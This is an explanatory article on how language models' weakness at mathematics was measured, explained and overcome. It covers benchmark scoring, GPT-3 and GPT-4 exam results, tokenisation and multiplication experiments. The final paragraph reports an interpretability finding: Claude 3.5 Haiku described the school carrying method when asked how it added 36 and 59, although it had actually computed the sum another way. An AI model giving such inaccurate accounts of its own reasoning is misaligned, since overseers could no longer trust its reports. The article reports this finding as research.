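# Mathematics and other tasks in language-model benchmarks: how the gap was measured, explained and reversed

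## What it means to say that a model is worse at mathematics

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and the most capable general-purpose models of a given date are called frontier models. From 2020 to 2023, researchers who tested language models repeatedly found that they could summarise, translate and recall facts but did badly at mathematics. Developers then began to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and most of the gap closed within about two years. It is harder to establish how large the gap was and what caused it, because the tests used to measure it differ in much more than their subject.

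### How models learn and how researchers test them

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Pretraining does not check whether the model's mathematics is correct. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer sets problems with known answers, and an automatic check rewards the model when its final answer is right. Models trained this way write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the final answer.

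Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with the practice, adds that the tasks stand in for some wider ability. Inferring that ability from a few hundred questions is a large step, and two problems regularly arise. One is contamination, when test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training text, so a high score may reflect memory. The other is saturation, when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

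### From a clear lag to a lead

Until 2023, models clearly lagged in mathematics. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a system that solved 55% of a set of grade-school problems, slightly fewer than a group of children aged nine to twelve solved, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (October 2026). The gap closed quickly in 2024 and 2025, as models trained to reason step by step mastered high-school competition papers and then reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved several hundred open research problems, and models were better at mathematics than at much of their other work.

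Models still seem to be better at some kinds of mathematics than others. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), published a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers doubted that models were better than all humans at all aspects of the subject, because programs that fast would then have produced a flood of results. Something like that flood came two months later, with hundreds of problems solved. This weakens his argument without quite refuting his conclusion, since those solutions can still leave whole kinds of mathematical work untouched.

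### Why two percentages cannot simply be subtracted

Suppose a model gets 60% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and 40% on a mathematics test where it has to produce the answer itself. The 20-point gap is not a direct measure of how much worse the model is at mathematics, because random guessing would get about a quarter of the general-knowledge questions right and almost none of the mathematics questions.

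The usual correction starts from a simple picture of the test-taker. Let k be the share of questions to which the model has the answer, and let it guess evenly among the four options on all the others. Its expected score is then k + (1 − k) × 0.25. If the score is 0.60, solving for k gives

(0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47.

On a test of 100 questions, the model knew the answers to about 47 and guessed at the other 53, getting 13 of those right. Without the correct guesses, its score on this test is 7 points above its mathematics score instead of 20.

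In general, with a raw score s and a chance level c, the corrected score is (s − c) / (1 − c). Examiners have long used an equivalent rule, which Frary, in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the number of right ones. With four options the proportion is one third, and 60 − 40/3 again comes to about 47. Some AI benchmarks use the formula because they mix question types. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it because the number of options varies from question to question. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, applies it because a score of 50% is no better than chance on a series of true-or-false judgements but is above chance on four-option questions.

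The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random, which Frederic Lord, a specialist in test theory, called "usually totally implausible" in Lord (1974), *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but can go no further, scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model did not know the answer to any question. So the 47% in the example is best read as a position on a scale from 0 for blind guessing to 100 for a perfect paper. Under a different assumption about how people answer, Lord still found the correction clearly superior to counting right answers.

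If every model answers every question, the correction for chance changes all scores on a test by the same rule and leaves their order unchanged. It then matters only for comparisons between tests with different chance levels. Claims that compare mathematics with general knowledge require such comparisons.

Even the remaining seven points may have nothing to do with mathematics, because a score is an average over the questions chosen for the test. Imagine a model that solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. It scores 74% on a test that is four-fifths easy and 26% on one that is four-fifths hard, a difference of 48 points for the same model in the same subject. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that difficulty was very unevenly spread in many of them. In ten, spreading the questions evenly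 would require shifting them by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range. The paper also found stretches of difficulty with no questions, within which a model can improve a good deal while its score hardly moves.

### Raw accuracy, human rank and a common scale

Researchers have compared mathematics with other subjects in three ways, and each carries its own assumptions.

Comparing raw accuracy means setting percentage scores side by side without adjustment. Across two tests, this assumes that they are equally hard and that guessing helps equally on both. For mathematics and general knowledge these assumptions mostly failed, since the best-known knowledge test of the period offered four options and the best-known mathematics tests asked for a written answer. Raw accuracy is more reliable for comparing successive models on one test, because the questions stay fixed, although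 contamination can still inflate the later scores. Scores near 0% or 100% mean little because, as the research group Epoch AI notes in explaining its own index, models of very different ability get much the same score there.

Ranking a model against human test-takers helps to account for an exam's difficulty. People also do badly on a hard exam, so a model's percentile can stay informative where its percentage score would not. The method needs a comparable group of people for each exam, and exams rarely have one. In the best-known dispute, OpenAI placed its model GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced that figure to a February sitting with many candidates who had already failed once. The same answers ranked at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed.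 Mathematics contests distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because the people who enter them are already good at mathematics. A median score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which students sit by invitation, is a very strong result among teenagers in general.

A deeper weakness of human rank is that human difficulty is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, has argued that a person's abilities tend to rise together from birth to adulthood, while a model can excel at one task and fail badly at a similar one, which he called "jagged intelligence". For example, the best model on one test read clock faces correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, at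 a time when models were already winning olympiad gold. Doing well on an exam is therefore much weaker evidence of related skills in a model than in a person.

A shared statistical scale can compare models without human test-takers. It borrows from item response theory, a method from school testing that uses records of who succeeds on what to place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on a single line. Ho and colleagues did this with models instead of pupils, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests together. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. They say this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity.

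The simplification has some support. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* analyzed 15 benchmarks and found a typical correlation of 0.79 between scores on two tests in the same field and 0.68 between scores on two tests in different fields, so a model that does well in mathematics tends to do well in coding. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this correlation is an effect of time, since newer models tend to do better than much older ones on almost everything.

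The scale can also mislead about whether models lag in mathematics. Epoch AI publishes a separate mathematics index, which it scales to the same level as its general index, so a weakness shared by all models would largely disappear from it. The index can show which models lean towards mathematics more than others do. Recent models differ in this respect. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is stronger on mathematics benchmarks than on software engineering, and that Anthropic's Claude models have usually shown the opposite pattern.

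### Four explanations of the lag

There are four main explanations for why models did badly at mathematics: the way numbers are split into tokens, memorisation in place of reasoning, the lack of any way to check their work, and a faulty comparison between tests. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 120 studies, covers memorisation and weak checking, along with arithmetic slips. Its description of steep declines on competition problems fits the models of 2022 and 2023 much better than those of 2026, but the explanations are still worth separating because each leads to a different prediction.

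Tokenisation determines how numbers enter the model. If an encoding cuts digits into groups of three from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 123456 becomes 123 and 456. The same chunk, 123, then stands for hundreds in one number and thousands in the other, which makes column-by-column addition awkward. Chatbots' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" has a similar cause, since the model receives chunks rather than letters. If tokenisation is the main cause, splitting digits differently should improve arithmetic but do little for problems whose difficulty lies in finding the idea.

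One suspected cause of the gap is that models reproduce solutions they have seen before instead of reasoning. Recall can be enough to answer a factual question, but not to solve a problem with new numbers. Amjad and colleagues attribute this reliance on memory to pretraining, which favours text that is plausible from one token to the next over derivations that hold from beginning to end. If this explanation is right, having test problems in the training data raises scores on familiar tests, so the real gap could have been larger than the measured one. An obvious test is to change the names and numbers in a well-known problem and see whether the score falls.

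The lack of any way to check the work matters because each step in a mathematical solution depends on the ones before it. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and nothing catches its errors, it gets a ten-step solution right only about 60% of the time, but it still gets a question that takes a single step of recall right 95% of the time. A model that is equally reliable at every step can therefore look much worse at mathematics. Amjad and colleagues give a small example in which a model reasons through a word problem about flowers, reaches the correct result of 5, and then gives 6 as its final answer. A check at the end would have caught the error. Computers can mark answers in mathematics, and this later helped the models improve because developers could train them on millions of attempts.

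The remaining possibility is that the comparison was flawed. In the worked example, guessing alone accounts for 13 of the 20 points, and harder questions on the mathematics side could account for the rest. This explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets, and it can be true alongside the others. But it cannot be the full explanation, because a test's format cannot explain a rise in scores on that same test. According to Mint, OpenAI's best model went from 23% to 95% on a single set of competition problems between mid-2023 and the end of 2024.

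## GPT-3 and GPT-4 on general exams and mathematics tests, 2020 to 2023

By 2020 language models were outgrowing their tests. The best models matched people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, about a year after its release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader exam, usually called MMLU. Its 15,908 four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free material online, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam and for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools.

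The largest model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers showed it up to five solved examples from a subject, then a new question, and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. GPT-3 therefore had to answer immediately, without writing any working, which is a serious handicap on a long multiplication, though not on a question about American presidents.

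### GPT-3's best and worst subjects

GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. Three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. GPT-3's scores varied widely around its average, and the spread looks wider after correcting for guessing, which sets the chance score to 0.

| MMLU subject | GPT-3's accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
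|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Policy (best) | 69% | 59% |
| College Medicine | 47.4% | 30% |
| College Mathematics | 35.0% | 13% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 29.9% | 7% |
| College Chemistry (worst) | 26% | 1% |
| All 57 subjects | 43.9% | 25% |

Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or technical ones that rely on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 picked up declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it). For example, it could correctly complete a sentence stating the order of operations in arithmetic (brackets, then multiplication, then addition), but it answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

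GPT-3 did better on College Mathematics than on Elementary Mathematics, the reverse of what we would expect from a student. Difficulty with calculation could explain this, because the elementary questions involve more of it. But it doesn't explain why GPT-3 also did badly on professional law and on questions about everyday moral situations, neither of which involves much arithmetic.

MMLU is better evidence of a lag than most comparisons between tests, since all its subjects share one format and one chance level, but it doesn't hold difficulty constant. On the whole exam, untrained people hired online scored 34.5%, and experts would score about 90%, an estimate based partly on educated guesses. The study also gives a human score for professional medicine, about 87% for candidates at the 95th percentile, but none for the mathematics subjects. Harder questions are unlikely to explain GPT-3's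 score on Elementary Mathematics, which was 17 points lower than its score on College Medicine. Faulty questions probably don't explain the lag either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites a review that found 2% of the MMLU mathematics questions it examined to be invalid, tied for the lowest rate among nine test sets.

### The MATH dataset

MMLU contains only a few hundred mathematics questions, so largely the same group built a test for mathematics alone. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The first few problems of a middle-school contest are often level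 1, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are level 5.

On MATH, a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. A program then checks it against the correct one, ignoring trivial differences in form, such as 0.5 versus 1/2.

The best score on MATH, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% when given eight solved examples. The GPT-2 model solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and about 4% of those at level 5.

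To see how people would do, the researchers gave six university students 20 random problems each and an hour to solve them, calculating by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40%. The next three solved 13, 14 and 15. A former contestant with a perfect score on one of the source contests and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each solved 18, or 90%. The medallist's only mistakes were small arithmetic errors. These figures are rough because there were so few people and problems, but the gap between 7% and 40% is too large for small samples to explain.

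GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and 5.2% on MATH, but this 39-point gap overstates how much worse it was at mathematics than at other subjects. Correcting for guessing lowers the MMLU score to 25% and removes about half of the gap. Difficulty explains an unknown part of the rest, because Hendrycks and colleagues took the MATH problems from contests used to find the best young mathematicians in the United States. The low MATH scores show that models could solve few competition problems. MMLU is better evidence that they were worse at mathematics than at other subjects.

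### Whether larger models would have been enough

On most language tasks of the time, models improved steadily as they grew. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "scaling is not currently solving MATH" and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Two of their results are enough to reproduce the estimate. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the one with 15 times as many scored 6.9%, so each fifteenfold increase in size bought 1.5 points. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 22 such increases:

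1.5 × 10⁹ × 15²² ≈ 10³⁵.

They concluded that progress would need new algorithms, not just larger models. The exact number means little because it extrapolates from a 1.5-point rise to one more than 20 times as large. Yet even if each increase in model size had added 3 points, the answer would still be about 10²², which is just as impractical. The estimate's weakness is that it assumes scores would keep rising at the same slow rate under the same kind of training. OpenAI's models later passed 40% after the company changed how it trained them. This fits the call for new methods, although it happened much sooner than such an estimate would suggest.

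The GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a full solution before its answer. The researchers suspected that one mistaken step led to errors in all the steps after it. This was an early sign that writing out the steps would not help until they became reliable enough to build on. The model was also badly overconfident. Its confidence, measured as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, was often close to 100%, and the values for right and wrong answers overlapped a good deal. A slightly smaller model got only about 40% of the answers right even when it was shown a correct solution with just the final answer removed.

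### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and tested it on exams designed for people. On multiple-choice questions, the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, which GPT-3 could not do on MMLU. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), with estimated percentiles among human test-takers in brackets. GPT-3.5 preceded GPT-4. The SAT is a college admissions test, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

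| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213/400 (about 10th) | 298/400 (about 90th) |
| SAT reading and writing | 670/800 (about 87th) | 710/800 (about 93rd) |
| SAT mathematics | 590/800 (about 70th) | 700/800 (about 89th) |
| GRE verbal | 154/170 (about 63rd) | 169/170 (about 99th) |
| GRE quantitative | 147/170 (about 25th) | 163/170 (about 80th) |
| GRE writing | 4/6 (about 54th) | 4/6 (about 54th) |
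| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 36/150 (10th to 19th) | 30/150 (6th to 12th) |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest | 30/150 (4th to 8th) | 60/150 (45th to 66th) |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| MATH | none given | none given |

OpenAI included some of the GSM8K and MATH training problems in GPT-4's training data, and it advised readers to treat the model's 92% on GSM8K as falling between a score on unfamiliar material and a score after full training for the test. It also lists chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, so the 35-point jump probably overstates how much the model itself improved.

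OpenAI gave no score for MATH. The closest figure is from Mint, which reports that the company's best model in mid-2023 scored 23% on the hardest problems of a high-school competition test that sounds very much like MATH.

The table's percentiles for the bar exam (90th) and the AMC 10 (6th to 12th) are both less reliable than they look. Readers usually notice the gap between them, which seems to suggest that the model could practise law but would do poorly in a school mathematics contest.

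### Why GPT-4 scored lower on the easier contest

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each contest has 25 multiple-choice questions and lasts 75 minutes, according to MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025). The AMC 10 is for students in grade 10 or below and the AMC 12 for those in grade 12 or below, so the AMC 10 should be easier, but GPT-4 scored half as much on it as on the AMC 12.

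On both the AMC 10 and the AMC 12, a correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, according to AoPS Wiki, a reference site for contest mathematics. GPT-4's 30 points on the AMC 10 therefore correspond to five correct answers, and its 60 points on the AMC 12 to ten. Each test has 25 questions with five options each, so random guessing would also get five right on average. Leaving every question blank would earn 37.5 points, more than GPT-4 scored on the AMC 10.

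Each contest has only 25 questions, so luck can affect the scores considerably. If GPT-4 had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly in both contests, its scores would still differ by five or more correct answers about one time in six. OpenAI's results for other versions of the models also suggest luck, because the contest with the higher score varies from version to version.

| Correct answers out of 25 | AMC 10 | AMC 12 |
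|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 before training on human feedback | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4 without images | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4 with images | 5 | 10 |
| Blind guessing, on average | 5 | 5 |

Only the last version of GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing, and only on the AMC 12. The difference between the contests may not be entirely due to chance. AMC 10 questions have to be solvable with what younger students have learned, so much of their difficulty must lie in finding the idea, while the AMC 12 can use more advanced techniques that may have been in textbooks the model was trained on. There are too few scores to be sure.

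The percentiles are also uncertain because the official score distributions for the 2022 contests were not out yet. OpenAI instead used those from two sittings in November 2021 and reported the lowest and highest percentiles it found, which for the AMC 12 were the 45th and 66th. It warned that the numbers "likely have wide uncertainty".

### The people behind a percentile

A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez showed that GPT-4's bar exam score ranked at the 90th percentile against February candidates, many of whom were repeating the exam, at about the 68th against all July candidates, and slightly below the median among those who passed. To rank it among first-time takers, he assumed a normal distribution, took the average of 287.6 from official data and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate.

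He also questioned the score itself. He could reproduce the multiple-choice part, but the people who marked GPT-4's essays had neither the official marking guidelines nor the training that bar examiners receive. If their marks are accepted, GPT-4's essays ranked at about the 15th percentile among those who passed, while its multiple-choice answers ranked at about the 69th. The essay result was poor for a model whose strength was supposed to be language.

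The AMC has the opposite bias, because it attracts keen mathematicians, whereas the SAT draws a far broader group of students who want to go to college. About 6% of AMC 12 entrants are invited to the next round, according to AoPS Wiki, so the contest has to separate strong students from very strong ones. A score in the 45th to 66th percentile of AMC 12 entrants may well be as good a result as one in the 89th percentile of SAT takers, but nobody has published the data that would settle this.

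The headline comparison therefore compares GPT-4 with a weak group of lawyers and a strong group of young mathematicians. Compared with qualified lawyers on the bar exam and contest entrants on the AMC 12, GPT-4 ranks near the middle of both groups, and the gap disappears. This comparison is fairer, although it depends on the better of GPT-4's two contest results.

### How much of the gap survives

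The SAT and the GRE allow a cleaner comparison, because the same people take the verbal and mathematical sections. GPT-3.5 ranked 17 percentile points lower in mathematics than in reading and writing on the SAT, and 38 points lower in quantitative than in verbal reasoning on the GRE. For GPT-4, one generation later, the gaps were at most half as large, at 4 points on the SAT and 19 on the GRE. GPT-4 answered 33 of 40 quantitative questions correctly on the GRE and 39 of 40 verbal ones.

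GPT-4's weakness on contest problems remains when the reference group changes. It answered 5 of 25 questions correctly on the AMC 10, which is what random guessing would produce on average. Its ten correct answers on the AMC 12 correspond to about 25% after the correction for guessing, compared with roughly two-thirds on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. GPT-4 had some preparation, since OpenAI trained it on MATH training problems, some of which come from earlier AMC contests. Memorization didn't inflate its scores either, since OpenAI's contamination check found one question in each contest that matched the training text, and GPT-4 got both wrong.

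GPT-4's other exam results suggest that it was not simply weaker at mathematics than at everything else. On Advanced Placement exams, which test high-school students on college-level material, it earned the top grade of 5 in statistics and a 4 in calculus, but only a 2 on each of the two English exams. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming exercises on the practice site Leetcode, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating in programming contests was below the 5th percentile.

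By 2023 the lag no longer covered all of mathematics. GPT-4 could handle school mathematics about as well as a good college applicant, but it failed on problems that need several linked steps and an idea that the question doesn't supply, in programming as well as mathematics. The exams can't show whether the cause was arithmetic, memorised solutions or unchecked mistakes, because OpenAI marked only the option the model chose. They do show that a flawed comparison doesn't adequately explain the failures on contest problems, though it explains much of the gap between GPT-4's bar exam and AMC percentiles.

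### MMLU and MATH as saturated tests

Neither test can settle such questions any more. The best models now match or exceed the human level on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI.

MATH remained useful slightly longer because researchers could test models on only its hardest problems. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses the 1,324 test problems at the highest difficulty level, which models had not yet saturated when the group chose them. If Mint's unnamed test is MATH, OpenAI's best model scored 95% on the hardest problems by the end of 2024, above the 90% that the olympiad medallist scored by hand in an hour on a mix of easy and hard ones. By 2025 models had also matched or come close to the human baseline on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a source of MATH's most difficult problems.

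Even before MATH was fully saturated, a rising score on it was a poor guide to performance on the hardest mathematics. *HARP* (2024), a collection of 5,409 American contest problems that extends up to the national olympiad, compared models' scores on MATH with their scores on its two highest difficulty levels. For most of the models, a higher score on MATH did not come with a matching improvement on the hardest problems, possibly because developers had fitted their models too closely to MATH's easier ones. All ten models, which date from 2024, failed one of the problems printed in the paper, though later models have far surpassed them.

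## Arithmetic and the way numbers are split into tokens

Tokenisation is the easiest of the four explanations to test by experiment, because researchers can isolate arithmetic by giving a model bare sums and then vary how the numbers are split into tokens. It explains a good deal of how the 2023 models performed on long additions, but much less of the rest of the mathematics lag.

### How a number reaches the model

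A tokeniser cuts text into tokens. Most use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a large sample of text. This compresses text well but ignores place value. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokeniser had a single token for some three-digit numbers but not others, so two numbers of the same length could split in different places.

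For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every one-, two- and three-digit number its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. A model asked to add 8734512 and 391278 would therefore receive them as 873 451 2 and 391 278.

```
            cut from the left     cut from the right
            873 451 2             8 734 512
          + 391 278             +   391 278
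          = 912 579 0           = 9 125 790
```

On the left, the first tokens are 873 and 391, but 873 stands for 8,730,000 and 391 for 391,000, so adding them doesn't help. On the right, the tokens line up by place value. The last pair is 512 + 278 = 790. The next is 734 + 391 = 1,125, which leaves 125 and a carry of 1. Adding the carry to the remaining 8 gives 9.

*IGC* (2025), which examined a Llama 3.1 model that groups digits the same way, adds that this is hard to learn because the model has to account for the length of the whole number.

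Several developers, including Google with PaLM and Meta with its early Llama models, have avoided the problem by giving each digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently led to better arithmetic, but notes that newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models still use tokens of up to three digits. Amjad and colleagues called number tokenisation "a persistent bottleneck" as recently as 2026.

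### Regrouping the digits with commas

The best evidence that the split matters comes from Singh and Strouse, who gave OpenAI's models 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, ten for each combination of lengths. Every number therefore took up exactly three tokens. The prompt included up to eight solved examples. OpenAI's service accepts text rather than tokens, so the researchers controlled the split by writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,734,512. No token contains both a digit and a comma, so the commas made the tokenizer group the digits from the right.

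With commas, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas might have helped for reasons other than grouping. They are common in ordinary text, so the format may have been familiar to the model, but spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks worked almost as well. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more computing steps. But when the researchers added separators or spaces while keeping the grouping from the left, the gain disappeared, and the separators often made results worse.

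In a further 1,300 additions, 400 had a sum with more digits than either number, as when two seven-digit numbers add up to an eight-digit one. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right when the numbers were written without commas. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, so the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain the failures.

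GPT-3.5 could cope with misaligned inputs, which is not quite what the worked example would lead us to expect. When the sum had as many digits as the longer number, as in that example, the model was right about 94% of the time with numbers written without commas, even though in two-thirds of these problems the two numbers had different lengths and their columns did not line up. Its accuracy fell sharply when the answer had to be split into tokens at different places from both inputs.

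GPT-3.5 could also fix the problem by adding the commas itself. When the examples led it to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question had commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped less.

Later versions of GPT-3.5 did just as badly without commas. The gap was smaller in GPT-4 and shrank again in its June 2023 version, but grew in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presumed to be a smaller model. They suggest that larger models learn to override an awkward split. This fits the results, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes.

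### Does the question or the answer matter more?

Later work has focused less on how a model reads numbers and more on how it writes them. A model writes one token at a time and must finish the calculation for each token before writing it. If 578 is a single token, the model must work out all three digits at once, and training corrects it only on the number as a whole, whereas making each digit a token gives the model a separate correction for each.

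Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch on three-digit additions and varied the two sides separately to find out which one matters. They wrote the numbers with the units first, so that each carry was available before the digit that depended on it. The accuracies below are averages over the five best training runs of each type.

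| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| one token per digit | one token per digit | 100% |
| one token per number | one token per digit | 98.6% |
| one token per digit | one token per number | 98.9% |
| one token per number | one token per number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that how the answer is split into tokens is what counts, because models that split it the same way learned at a similar pace. The accuracies support this less clearly, since models that had to write the answer as a single token did almost as well as the others if they could read the question digit by digit. The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Before writing anything, models that answered digit by digit had worked out only the first digit, while models that answered in a single token had worked out all three digits, however the question was split.

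The experiment covers only tiny models and short sums, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. It does suggest that comparisons between models are often muddled. Of 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, only 11 mentioned how their models split numbers, and 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so.

### Multiplication fails even with one token per digit

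The way numbers are split into tokens does not seem to be the main obstacle to learning multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers. They gave each digit its own token and put the units first, so that carries ran in the same order as the model wrote the digits. After standard training on 80,800 examples, a small model with two layers got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the full products. A model with twelve layers did no better.

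The obstacle was the number of earlier results that each digit depends on. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Then, for position k of the product,

running sum at k = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from position k − 1).

At each position, the model writes the last digit of the running sum into the answer and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, position 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. Position 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

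In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on six others. The model has to combine digits from across the whole question, which researchers call a long-range dependency.

Under standard training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in the middle. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each of which reduces its current error. Bai and colleagues conclude that these steps left the model stuck in a state where it handles the easy digits but doesn't collect the products needed for the others. Adding layers didn't help because the model got stuck in the same state.

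A different training method, implicit chain of thought, reached 100% with the same two-layer design. At first the training examples included the working, with partial products and running totals. The researchers then removed a few tokens of working at each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left, so the model had to do internally the steps it had previously written down.

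In the successful model, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored each product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer retrieved the products needed for the next digit of the answer. For the third digit from the right, these were a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, plus the products that determine the carry. The researchers could read the running sum from this model's internal state much more accurately than from the failed model's.

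The researchers then returned to standard training and added one extra target, the running sum at each position. The two-layer model reached 99% without seeing any written working. This is the most convincing result in the study because the extra target supplied the one thing that seemed to be missing and changed little else. The method is specific to multiplication, however, since the researchers had to know the right intermediate quantity in advance.

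Bai and colleagues did not compare ways of splitting numbers, so their results leave open how much harder multiplication would be with longer tokens. Model size also matters, since they mention earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%. By 2025 the best models could multiply far longer numbers if they reasoned first, so the University of Chicago's article about the study, *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, goes too far when it says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. The claim is fair for models that must answer at once.

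Researchers disagree about whether multiplication itself requires long-range dependencies. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of text and processing it with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wei laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A program with 321 adjustable parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to six binary digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without an error. Transformers given the same grid failed on longer numbers.

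The grid already contains every partial product, so part of the computation is done in advance. Wei's result is still compatible with the Chicago study, because language models read a line of text and so have to handle the dependencies whether or not multiplication requires them in principle.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

These experiments used small models built for a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They replaced part of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret, traced which internal features contributed to the answer, and tested such links by suppressing features in the original model.

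Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths rather than in columns. One path estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a result near 92. The other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

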